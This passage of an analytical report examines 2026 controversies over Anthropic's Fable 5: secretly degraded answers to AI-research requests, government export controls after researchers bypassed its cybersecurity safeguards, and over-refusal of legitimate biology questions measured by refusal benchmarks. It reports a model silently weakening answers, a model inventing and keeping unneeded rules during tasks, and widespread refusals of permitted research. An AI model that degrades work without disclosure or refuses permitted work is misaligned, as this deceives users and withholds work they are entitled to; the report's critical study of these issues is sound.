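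This is a real trade-off, and it weakens Lambert's inference that a strange method must have had a commercial purpose. But Anthropic had set its own deadline and could have delayed the model until a visible filter was ready. It had commercial reasons not to wait, since it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week earlier, although no public evidence shows that the filing affected the schedule.

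Anthropic also gave more reasons for the limit. In the system card, it had cited the pace of AI development and its terms of service. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that a spokesperson added national security. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up, for example by optimising their chips. All these reasons may be sincere, but they justify different limits. Concern about the pace of AI applies to every rival, but concern about foreign chips gives little reason to weaken an American academic's answers. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 curbs*, pointed out that Anthropic meant the curbs to keep out China's laboratories, but the fiercest backlash came from Western researchers.

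Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June, listing the change at the front and keeping a short description of the old safeguard. That record matters because several journalists misdescribed the policy. Engadget and Quiroz-Gutierrez both wrote that Fable 5 had secretly passed requests to a less capable model, which the original card had expressly ruled out. The difference is important because people have tested and used the weaker model for months and know roughly what to expect of it, while a strong model that has been deliberately impaired may fail in ways nobody has seen before.

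### Limiting, hiding and exempting

The critics were making three complaints, and the reversal dealt with only one of them.

Some objected to any limit on help with AI research. Willison welcomed the new visibility but wrote that dropping the whole category of refusals would be far better. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that bans on using a model to build competitors, like the one in its terms of service, are standard across the industry. But a filter also stops people who would ignore a contractual ban, along with some who never meant to break it. Companies often refuse to help competitors, and few people call that censorship. Critics reply that the best model is now an important tool for building the next one. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* describes access to such models as a new form of power, but also acknowledges that forcing a company to sell to its competitors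 has downsides. Whether the limit was justified depends partly on how much Fable 5 helps with AI research, and there was little public evidence on that in June. In Anthropic's own tests, the underlying model performed well below the company's human engineers.

Hiding the limit is much harder to defend, and Anthropic stopped defending it within a day. A researcher who received a deliberately poor answer might spend days looking for a mistake in their own work, or publish a wrong result. With an honest refusal, they would have lost a minute and gone to another model. Transformer took the company's possible motives seriously but thought none of them justified concealment.

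The complaint that Anthropic exempted itself received no answer. Anthropic's staff went on using the same underlying model to build its successors. One user on X joked that when the company talked about pausing AI research, it had meant pausing everyone else's. Howard proposed reversing the policy, so that the laboratory with the best model could not use it for frontier research but everyone else could. He claimed that the frontier would then stand still "by definition", which is wrong because a rival with access to the best model could use it to build a better one. His rule would instead close the gap between laboratories, which would reduce the concentration of power but probably also bring more developers to the dangerous stage at once.

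Still, Howard identified a weakness in Anthropic's stated reason. If the danger lies in the overall pace of AI development, the leading developer's own use of its model matters at least as much as its customers' use. Anthropic can answer only by claiming it is a safer developer than the others, and outsiders who already doubt its motives are unlikely to take its word for it. Transformer concluded that the company's motives, which outsiders cannot know, should matter less than who gets to decide.

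### The government's order

On Friday 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it suspended both models for all customers. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that the company had 90 minutes to do so.

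Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad when the order came. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to give the Department of War full access to its models because, it said, the contract language would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and the two were still heading for court. Some people suspected the government of retaliating, while others suspected Anthropic of trying to crush its competitors. Both groups could point to a motive, but neither had proof.

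The Center for AI Safety made the best case for intervening. Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so if the safeguards were easy to get around, the public version might pose the kind of risk that leads governments to intervene in other technologies. The argument depends on how easily people could bypass them. Transformer reported that researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within hours and come close to a general bypass within days. At the end of June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal bypass.

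Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse course, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that security teams often need a proof of concept, a small piece of code that shows a flaw is real, before they can understand and repair it. The security leaders fear that if the government punishes companies whose models can do this kind of work, those companies may remove abilities that defenders already use, while Chinese developers and state-backed hackers keep theirs. Stamos said the administration had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research".

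Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, wrote that the prompts in question supported defensive work. She also predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic had asked a well-known bug hunter, who had advised the government, to help assess Amazon's concerns, and Axios reports that the administration then portrayed the researcher as a "radical Democrat".

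The signatories had a strong point about precedent but a weaker one about how much defenders had lost with the public model. Anthropic's classifiers already blocked Fable 5 from much of the work the signatories had in mind, including searches for security flaws. The greater loss was Mythos 5, which Project Glasswing partners were using to protect important software.

### Restoration, with more false positives

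The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The newsletter adds that, according to a reported letter from Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to cooperate on future releases and to tell the government about malicious activity.

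*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's cybersecurity classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company argues that most successful attempts to get around the filters reach only into this margin, so what they obtain is unlikely to hurt anyone, and that Amazon's technique was one of these. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

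By Anthropic's own account, the new filter's benefit was small. The company had tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found them too. In the single case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model the company tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. If that is right, an attacker blocked by the filter could have used another model, and programmers had requests blocked for very little extra safety. Moussouris's prediction seems to have been broadly correct.

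Anthropic writes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word for this, and officials had reportedly told the center earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations. The lack of published evaluations made the government's decision harder to judge and left Anthropic without independent support for its account.

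### A company's limit and a government's

Within a week, Anthropic both imposed a limit and was the target of another, and its objections to the government resembled its critics' objections to Anthropic. It argued that users could get the same help from other models, and it asked for a "durable, transparent process" and rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Lambert and Howard had wanted transparency and equal treatment from Anthropic a few days earlier.

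The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic. A company has more freedom to decide what it sells than a state has to stop the sale, and customers whom Anthropic refuses can go to OpenAI. Earlier in June, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block or reverse a release when outside assessments show unacceptable risk. With the June order, officials in effect used that power without the assessments. Anthropic could consistently support the power and object to how officials used it, although a company that asks for government oversight can expect some decisions to go against it.

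The critics accused Anthropic of sabotage and of deceiving its users, but they called the government's conduct arbitrary. Adam Gleave, who heads the research group FAR.AI, called the government's process "very ad hoc", and Stamos said it was closer to China than to the United States he recognised. The difference in criticism makes sense because Anthropic's limit was hidden from users, while the government's order was public but abrupt, which made further orders hard to predict.

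Few of the people who protested against one limit have commented publicly on the other, so silence is weak evidence of anyone's position. Lambert, however, had connected the two before the order. He wrote that no private company would end up with sole control of such powerful technology, and that governments would want either to control AI or to have it open. He saw this as a reason to support open models, which neither a company nor an official can switch off. Both Lambert and his opponents can cite the order as a vivid example, his opponents because a government that finds a problem in an open model cannot recall it for two weeks while somebody fixes it.

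Others rejected the choice between company and state. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation, compared companies that regulate themselves to players who referee their own match. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, preferred a technically capable agency that works closely with companies, plus outside audits and legal liability. She also suggested assessing each company's strongest models every few months, because checks that must finish before a release will be under pressure to hurry. Regular assessments would also cover models that a company uses only internally, and so address the exemption that Howard complained about.

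On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said that this should not become the normal way to release a model. The government was therefore not singling out Anthropic by the end of the month, though it had treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI.

### What happened to trust

Anthropic apologised for a poor trade-off, admitting an error of judgement, but Lambert and Ball had accused it of something closer to bad faith. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, the company treated a complaint about its integrity as one about its ability, and a quick repair does more to restore trust in ability than in integrity. On 11 June, Lambert added a note to his essay praising the quick change but saying it did not fully address the trust that Anthropic had broken.

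Anthropic had nevertheless disclosed the policy itself. Willison believed that the company had never before announced silent interventions of this kind. Earlier ones, if there were any, could have gone unnoticed, because outsiders have little chance of detecting such a measure unless the developer discloses it. A rival that watched the June protest could have concluded either that it should not secretly weaken its answers or that it should not write about doing so. It is unclear which lesson developers took. Readers who punish disclosure more severely than silence give companies a reason to disclose less.

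The damage is hard to measure. The polls published that month dealt with broader worries, such as jobs, and loud critics on social media are a poor sample of customers. Goldman notes that users had complained earlier in the year about quiet changes to Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so trust was already weakened before the June protest. Business customers may also pull back for other reasons. The Decoder reports that Microsoft restricted Fable 5 internally because Anthropic had begun storing prompts and answers to run its new safety checks, even though Anthropic had announced the change. The data is kept for 30 days, or for up to two years when Anthropic flags a violation.

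The clearest sign of lasting harm came more than five months later, in late November, when users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, which Anthropic denied. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) describes complaints about a range of uses, including AI research. Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder who also had a contract with Anthropic, said that Claude tried to undermine AI research at every stage, and he built a tool called DoNotSabotage to keep his work away from Claude. According to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, Jake Kozloski, who runs an AI matchmaking company, complained that Claude had quietly added rules that ignored customers' preferences about skin colour. By then people were using "sabotage" to describe quite different things, including a model's apparent moral objection to a task.

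Edwin Arbus, who handles product and community communication at Anthropic, replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage anyone. He acknowledged that Anthropic had weakened some answers in the first two days after Fable 5's release, and that failing to tell users had been a mistake. According to Infobae's *“Claude no sabotea el trabajo”, asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), he explained the new complaints by saying that Claude may invent extra rules for itself during a long task and keep following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had seen this "excess of caution" in several settings, including its own internal work, and advised users to ask Claude to review its rules and delete the ones it no longer needed.

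His explanation is plausible, and the accusers had weak evidence. Drew Breunig, another start-up founder, pointed out that questioning a chatbot about its own behaviour proves nothing, because it nearly always apologises, even when it made the right choice. But Breunig also thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the frontier of AI.

The June policy helps explain why a false accusation of sabotage would be hard to dispel. Suppose, using invented rates, that Claude gives a bad answer to 20 percent of ordinary requests and 60 percent of deliberately weakened ones. If the system weakens 30 percent of a research group's requests, slightly more than half of the group's bad answers come from the weakening. For an average user, with 0.03 percent of requests weakened, the weakening causes only about one bad answer in a thousand. Nearly every user who suspected sabotage would be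 mistaken, and none could find out. A visible limit removes this doubt by showing a notice, as long as users believe there are no hidden limits.

That condition no longer fully holds. Arbus confirmed that Anthropic had limited the AI-research abilities of the later model Fable 5.2, but he insisted that this affected only what the model could do and did not secretly spoil anyone's work. Breunig cited the same limit as a reason for the lost trust. Anthropic had disclosed the limit, but a user who runs into it gets a worse answer without notice, much as in June. Unlike the June restriction, a weakness built into a model should not depend on a filter's guess about who is asking or why. Outsiders can therefore look for it by comparing Fable 5.2 with its rivals on the same research tasks, and they can publish the results without Anthropic's permission.

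## Biologists and blocked research questions

Anthropic announced its limit on biology at launch, unlike its limit on AI research, which it initially hid but disclosed within two days. Until August, Fable 5 sent almost every biology question to a weaker model, and it still sends professional research there. Anthropic has openly described this as a trade-off, so biologists had little reason to accuse the company of deception. They complained instead that it did not understand their work or did not care about it.

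### Why biology drew so many complaints

Few customers ask how to spread a training run over many machines, but nearly everybody asks about a symptom, a blood test or a child's homework. The biology filter therefore blocked questions from people who had never thought of themselves as researchers. The app showed a notice each time, so they could post a screenshot.

Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 for some of the work it blocked. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes the company's claim that the model had a big lead over other platforms in drug discovery and scientific research, as well as the safeguards that rerouted questions on biology and chemistry. A drug company that bought access because of that claim would have received an older model's answers to many of its questions.

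*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and professor at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, complained on X within a day of Fable 5's release that the model flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. When the model came back on 1 July, Unutmaz posted a screenshot of it apparently declining to list the ten biggest unanswered questions in cancer research. Unutmaz asked whether this was how Anthropic supported science, and gave up on the model. Another user, Jesse Genet, posted a blocked question about mitochondria and wrote that the company was "on the wrong side of history".

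According to NDTV Profit, the user who asked about mitochondria got a basic answer with the notice attached. Any recent model can explain mitochondria, so the user lost very little information, but the notice hurt their opinion of Anthropic, which seemed to regard a school question as a threat. Some critics also had something to promote. The account HealthRanger called the model "totally nerfed" and recommended a free alternative for questions on vaccines and natural cures.

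People who work on biological defence had a more serious complaint. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter published five days after the release, praised the underlying model at length. It reported that in Anthropic's own tests the model sped up protein-design tasks tenfold, and that molecular biologists in a blind comparison preferred its hypotheses to those of specialist models about 80 percent of the time. These results in effect showed biologists how much they lost when a question was blocked. The newsletter's writer then showed a blocked question of their own and mentioned another from Stephen D. Turner.

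### What scientists reported

Most of the detailed first-hand complaints come from users of OpenAI's tools. A researcher with a deadline in August started the forum thread in which the Taiwanese virologist wrote. The researcher had left Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, running a research task overnight, but it stopped and displayed the notice about biological research. The researcher asked for whatever part of the answer OpenAI allowed and got the same notice again.

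The researcher, who uses the tools for genomics, sequencing, teaching and scientific writing, had reported nearly the same problem a year earlier, when OpenAI's systems blocked laboratory protocols for containing "actionable steps". In the post, the researcher argues that broad restrictions most burden scientists in Brazil and other countries where computing power, software and laboratory reagents are already hard to get. The researcher asks for a filter that can tell ordinary research from dangerous research, and for access that does not depend on belonging to a selected institution. The word "censoring" appears only in the post's title.

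Others who replied in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* described different problems. A diabetes researcher complained mainly about delays from an extra check at every turn of the conversation, though the model also occasionally blocked harmless requests. Someone else had finished a manuscript and only wanted the spelling checked. An American doctoral student in immunology, whose department pays for a personal account, estimated that the limits affected half of the student's work.

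In a separate thread, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, csernab wrote that OpenAI's systems had often blocked tasks in recent weeks, including debugging code, searching for papers and summarising results. csernab believed that Trusted Access was open only to people in the United States, or at least very hard for individuals to get. A reply signed "Smith" linked to the application form but did not say which countries qualified.

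Several of these scientists were changing tools or planning to. The diabetes researcher intended to go back to Claude, while Unutmaz had just abandoned it in disgust. A researcher who works on language models of genomes, commenting on Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, would not even try to talk to Fable. The scientist designing a Lassa fever vaccine in response to a call from Nigeria's government used DeepSeek to finish designing the parts of the virus that the vaccine would show to the immune system, and was ready to test them in the laboratory. This scientist supports safeguards in principle, but asks what a limit achieves if it only sends people to a system with a different threshold.

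One honest account is enough to show that a kind of block exists, such as a filter stopping a spelling check. Such accounts cannot show how common the blocks are, because people whose questions go through have no reason to post, and nobody on a forum has to prove that they are a virologist. Readers also rarely see the whole exchange. The person whose spelling check was stopped did not say what the manuscript was about, and the filter may have reacted to its subject instead of to the request. Measuring how often blocks happen requires putting a fixed set of questions to several models and counting the blocks.

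The complaints are more informative about trust. Mayer and colleagues distinguish competence from goodwill, and the forum users doubt both. The virologist's phrase "dumbest bot" is about competence, while the complaint that biology is being "monopolized" is about motives. The opening post connects the two, because a company that leaves the same fault in place for a year starts to seem indifferent to it.

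### The rewritten classifier

Anthropic made its main concession on 7 August, in a post that sorts biology requests into four bands: clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests, a safety margin like the one around the cybersecurity filters, and clearly harmless requests. The company wants to block the first two. At launch, the classifier blocked the entire safety margin and many requests that Anthropic would now call clearly harmless.

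Over several weeks, Anthropic's staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. After retraining the classifier, they checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use requests. In the company's own tests, the change cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. Users should now see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, and doctors can get more help with clinical tasks.

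The headline in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) described the issue as "access versus catastrophe". This is close to Anthropic's description of the trade-off, but it fits the first half of the update poorly. Blocking a question about a blood test prevented no catastrophe, so allowing it gave up no protection. The hard trade-off concerns dual-use questions, and Anthropic did not change how it handles those. Fable 5 still passes questions on virology, toxicology, molecular design and the rest of professional drug development to Claude Opus 5.

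The update therefore helped patients and students long before it helped scientists. Given enough examples, a classifier can learn to tell homework from laboratory work because the two read differently. But its input is only the text, not the intent behind it, so more careful rules will shrink the safety margin while doing little for someone whose profession falls within the dual-use band. Cremieux's anonymous biologist had called the company's approach "a confused mixture of ungrounded rhetoric, poor execution, and fear-mongering". The August change addresses only the charge of poor execution.

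In cybersecurity, Anthropic allows some dual-use work and blocks the rest. Since September, it has let its public model Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, which it previously blocked, but it still blocks building exploits. The most likely reason for treating biology more strictly is that a maintainer can quickly patch a software flaw once someone finds it, while nobody can protect a population from a new germ as fast. A developer could still take a similar approach to virology by looking for tasks, such as studying how an infected cell changes, that help research a good deal and help an attacker little.

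### Who gets access

Both companies have responded to professional biologists by offering trusted access. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program loosens only the biology safeguards. It had enrolled its first participants by August, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. When Anthropic announced Fable 5.1 in September, only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users. The company said it was working with the government to admit more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for the current version, invites life scientists to apply but still describes those with access as vetted organisations.

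OpenAI has several access routes for different customers. Its help page limits the special access programme to "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI reviews their governance and biosafety controls before admitting them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for life sciences* requires applicants to warrant, on the customer's behalf, that the organisation has ways to report misconduct and controls against abuse by its own staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* describes Rosalind Biodefense, under which the company pays for selected teams to use its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. Early partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the vaccine initiative CEPI.

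| Programme | Who can apply | Who has trouble getting in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists, with access so far going to vetted organisations | Scientists outside the United States in the first months; people with no organisation behind them |
| OpenAI: special access | Select institutions with a service agreement | Staff of universities that have no contract |
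| OpenAI: trusted access for life sciences | Organisations that can vouch for their own controls | People who pay for a personal subscription |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | Academic, nonprofit, government-affiliated and smaller teams with a clear public benefit | Teams whose research has no defensive purpose |

OpenAI's list of approved uses covers almost everything the forum users were doing. It includes genomics, bioinformatics, laboratory research support, vaccine development, and scientific education under an institution's supervision, so OpenAI evidently regards this work as legitimate. The virologist in Taiwan and the doctoral student in immunology are blocked because neither can sign on behalf of a university.

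There is a decent argument for dealing with organisations rather than individuals. A university has a biosafety committee, can notice when an employee behaves oddly, and stands to lose its own access if it ignores a warning. An identity card proves who somebody is but not what they intend. A developer would also find it expensive to vet hundreds of thousands of individuals, and might do it badly.

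But a service agreement is weak evidence of any of this. It shows that an institution has a budget for software. The Taiwanese virologist's university may well supervise its laboratories properly, but it has no budget for OpenAI. The forum users suggested evidence that an individual could supply, such as an institutional email address, a staff identity card, grant numbers and published papers. Lambert made a similar proposal for AI research. He thought Anthropic should have set up a programme to give academics and nonprofit researchers the model without the safeguards, after checking who they were as banks do with customers. A capable state could probably pass any of these checks, but it could also pass an institutional one.

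Anthropic has meanwhile made its models cheaper for scientists without loosening its restrictions. It offers a discounted plan to the heads of academic and nonprofit laboratories, and any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Biologists and chemists who use these offers still get only Opus-class models. The writer concerned about Brazil described inequalities in both what laboratories can afford and which models they can use, and the offers address only the first.

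Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports work done with its Mythos and Opus models and acknowledges that the company's most capable model blocks life science research. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had designed proteins of the kind that drug developers look for, to bind to 12 targets, including a Nipah virus protein. Two outside organisations tested the designs, and nearly half worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. A scientist outside the access programme who asked Fable 5.1 for the same help would have received an answer from a weaker model.

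The outside tests make it hard to dismiss these results as advertising. People who accept the safety framing can take the results as confirmation that the ability is real and worth guarding, while critics can see a company doing biology that it does not let other people do. Both inferences are fair, but the critics' case would be weaker if Anthropic published how many scientists had applied to its programme and how many it had admitted.

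It is not obvious how much excluded scientists lose. In Anthropic's latest protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored only slightly higher than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, at 85.1 percent against 82.6 percent. But that Opus score came from a version without safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot use. Anthropic's verification programme also relaxes the safeguards on Opus, so the public version presumably blocks some professional work. On this evidence, protein designers lose more from the safeguards than from switching to a weaker model, though this may not hold for other kinds of biology.

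### The accounts Anthropic closed

In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models that included five cases from biology. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* recounts one from May. Anthropic's biology classifier flagged a user who wanted Claude to write a grant proposal for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger abilities. The project would have studied changes in how well chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades the immune system. The proposal also had links to a military research institute, a combination Anthropic found especially worrying. Other cases involved similar research on bird flu and a catalogue of toxins from venom. Anthropic banned the accounts.

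Anthropic described the people as working scientists and did not claim to have caught anyone building a weapon. It wrote that "we do not assert that they intended harm" and withheld their names and institutions to protect them. But it said the researchers had disguised the purpose of their work, and it described other concealment. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which retells New York Times reporting, one researcher used rented servers in the United States and an automatically generated account to reach Claude from a region where Anthropic does not offer it. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions.

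Under the safety framing, the restrictions exist for cases like this one. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told the Times that nobody announces a plan to kill everybody, and that the real situations are full of nuance. Anthropic had to decide without knowing the researchers' intentions. If it was wrong to cut off access, some scientists lost a subscription, but if it had wrongly left access in place, it might have helped a weapons programme. Account checks are also weak when many people can use one account, as on this shared platform.

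Someone who views the restrictions as censorship will think Anthropic punished scientists without accusing them of anything. Governments fund this kind of research and journals publish it, as they did with the ferret experiments on bird flu. Armies also do a lot of ordinary medical research, because soldiers catch the same diseases as everyone else. The scientists' anonymity protects them, but it also prevents their colleagues from judging whether Anthropic treated them fairly.

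The coverage gives the marketing reading some support. Engadget's headline states as fact that the scientists were furthering weapons research, which is more than the company asserted, and such a story makes the model look powerful and its owner look watchful. But the report also covered propaganda, surveillance and software exploits that people had made with Anthropic's products, which few companies would want to publicize. Doubts about the motive do little to settle whether closing the accounts was right.

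The concealment is the strongest part of Anthropic's case, though some of it is poor evidence of harmful intent. Anyone who uses Claude from an unsupported region has to hide their location, whatever their intentions. Doing so breaks Anthropic's rules, which is enough reason to close an account but only a weak reason to suspect the user of developing a weapon. Hiding the purpose of the work is stronger evidence, because an honest scientist usually has no need to.

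Broad filters make evasion a less reliable clue to a user's intent. A biologist whose harmless questions keep failing will start to reword them, leave out the name of the virus, or split the task into pieces. One user in the OpenAI thread, who wanted help with a manuscript, asked whether there was any way to "bypass" the notices. To the developer, such a person begins to look like someone with something to hide. Each false positive a developer removes makes evasion rarer among honest users, and so more informative when it occurs. Developers therefore have a security reason to want precise filters, apart from the convenience of biologists.

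The chikungunya case also dates from May, before Anthropic had released Fable 5 or its near-total block on biology. Anthropic's classifier for earlier models flagged the request, and the company then looked into who was asking and closed the account. This suggests that a developer can use a filter to flag requests for review as well as to block them. Flagging lets more honest work through, but the user may get some help before anyone responds, and it is unclear from press accounts how much Claude had given. It also requires the developer to keep and read its customers' conversations, the practice that led Microsoft to restrict Fable 5 internally.

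## How often models refuse legitimate research

Scientists' complaints show that models block legitimate research, but measuring how often requires putting the same questions to many models. Three groups published such tests for biology between May and July 2026. Their refusal rates differ widely, mostly because they chose different questions to represent harmless work, but all three found Anthropic's models among the most likely to refuse.

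### Three tests and their makers

For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) arranged 141 requests for help with protein design in 47 sets of three, keeping the task nearly the same within each set but changing the target. One set asks for a protein that binds tightly to a receptor on human cells, then to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a staphylococcus toxin. Following official lists of dangerous germs and toxins, they classify the first request as benign, the second as borderline and the third as dual-use. They put every request to 19 models five times and had three other language models judge the answers. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, refused 0.1 percent of requests, while Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 94.6 percent.

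*BioTIER* is a set of 542 prompts from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Fifteen specialists wrote the prompts and sorted them by who should get an answer. They put 249 off limits to the general public and almost everyone else, reserved 149 for verified scientists, and thought models should answer the other 144 for anyone. Some of these harmless prompts deliberately touch on risky subjects, such as virology, without asking for anything dangerous. SecureBio tested 52 models as an unverified user would encounter them, so the models should have refused the first two groups. They refused between 5.6 percent (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of those prompts. Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 percent.

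The third test, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), covers AI agents, which open files and run software to finish a task. It contains 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented threats whose danger lies in the attached data. One threat is a request for instructions to produce and purify an unnamed protein, which an agent can identify as a toxin only by examining the sequence file. One routine task is a request for small proteins that bind to cobra toxin, which is similar to the work behind antivenoms. Across 16 pairings of a model with the software that runs it, agents refused 7 to 74 percent of the routine tasks and 1 to 62 percent of the threats.

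The groups that tested refusals have different interests in the results. Wintermute and colleagues work for American Wetware and LatchBio, and LatchBio ran the tests on its own platform. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who co-wrote the study, describing the daily experience of using leading models for bioengineering as "one of frustration". Weidener and colleagues work for Applied Scientific Intelligence and are concerned that one refusal can stop an automated protein-design process. Both groups have reason to want fewer refusals. SecureBio has more reason to worry about models answering requests they should refuse. It received funding from Sentinel Bio, Coefficient Giving and several AI firms, but reports that none of them influenced the prompts or the analysis. The finding about Anthropic is more credible because groups with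 such different interests agree on it.

### Why the refusal rate misleads

A ranking by refusal rate would make Kimi K2.6 the safest model in RefusalBench. But Kimi refused 91.5 percent of the benign requests and 95.3 percent of the dual-use ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. A better measure is Youden's *J*, a statistic from medical testing:

*J* = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

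A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or refuses nothing scores 0. Kimi scores 0.953 − 0.915, or about 0.04. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scores highest at 0.79, although it ranks seventh by overall refusals.

The score then depends on which requests count as dangerous. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 openly harmful prompts, which ask for practical help with causing harm and mention no defensive purpose. The table gives the score both ways.

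| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | *J* with dual-use | Openly harmful refused | *J* with openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 100% | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96.0% | 0.92 |
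| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 1.3% | 0.01 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro does poorly on the first score and very well on the second. It helped with most dual-use requests, at least in part, and refused nearly all the openly harmful ones. Many people would want this, since someone who asks for a protein that binds to a toxin is more likely to be making an antidote than a weapon. Gemini fails by Anthropic's standard, because Anthropic wants its public models to block dual-use work and reserves help with it for vetted users. The paper relies mainly on the first score, while Applied Scientific Intelligence's public results page, *RefusalBench*, ranks models by the second.

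A rising refusal rate can also look like an improvement when a model is getting worse. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, overall refusals rose from 75 to 91 percent. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on those. Of the 23 requests that only Opus 4.7 usually refused, 21 were benign. Opus 4.8 refused 57 percent of the benign requests, though a partly different panel of judges scored it.

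Refusal rates also leave out partial answers. Nine of the 18 leading models in RefusalBench refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests but answered at least a tenth of them partially, with hedges and omissions. These answers could range from a full procedure with a disclaimer to almost nothing, and nobody has yet classified them.

Refusal rates for the same model also differ between tests. GPT-5.5 refused 58 percent of the benign requests in RefusalBench but about 2 percent or fewer of the harmless prompts in BioTIER. This is probably because BioTIER's harmless prompts are mostly short and conceptual, while RefusalBench asks for step-by-step design work. A student might therefore almost never see GPT-5.5 refuse, while a protein engineer could expect more refusals than answers. Kimi refused more than 90 percent of RefusalBench's benign requests but fewer than 30 percent of BioTIER's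 dangerous ones, and neither paper explains why.

Scores also go out of date quickly. SecureBio retested four models in July, weeks after the first run. On the prompts that models should refuse, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67 to 52 percent and Grok 4.20's from 80 to 68 percent. Only Claude Opus 4.8's score stayed the same. The models' names had not changed, so a scientist who chose one in May for its score could have been using quite a different system by July.

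### Whether safer models must refuse more harmless requests

A filter in effect scores each request for danger and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. A more accurate filter can block more dangerous requests without blocking more harmless ones. Whether greater safety requires refusing more harmless requests therefore depends on how much more accurate filters can become.

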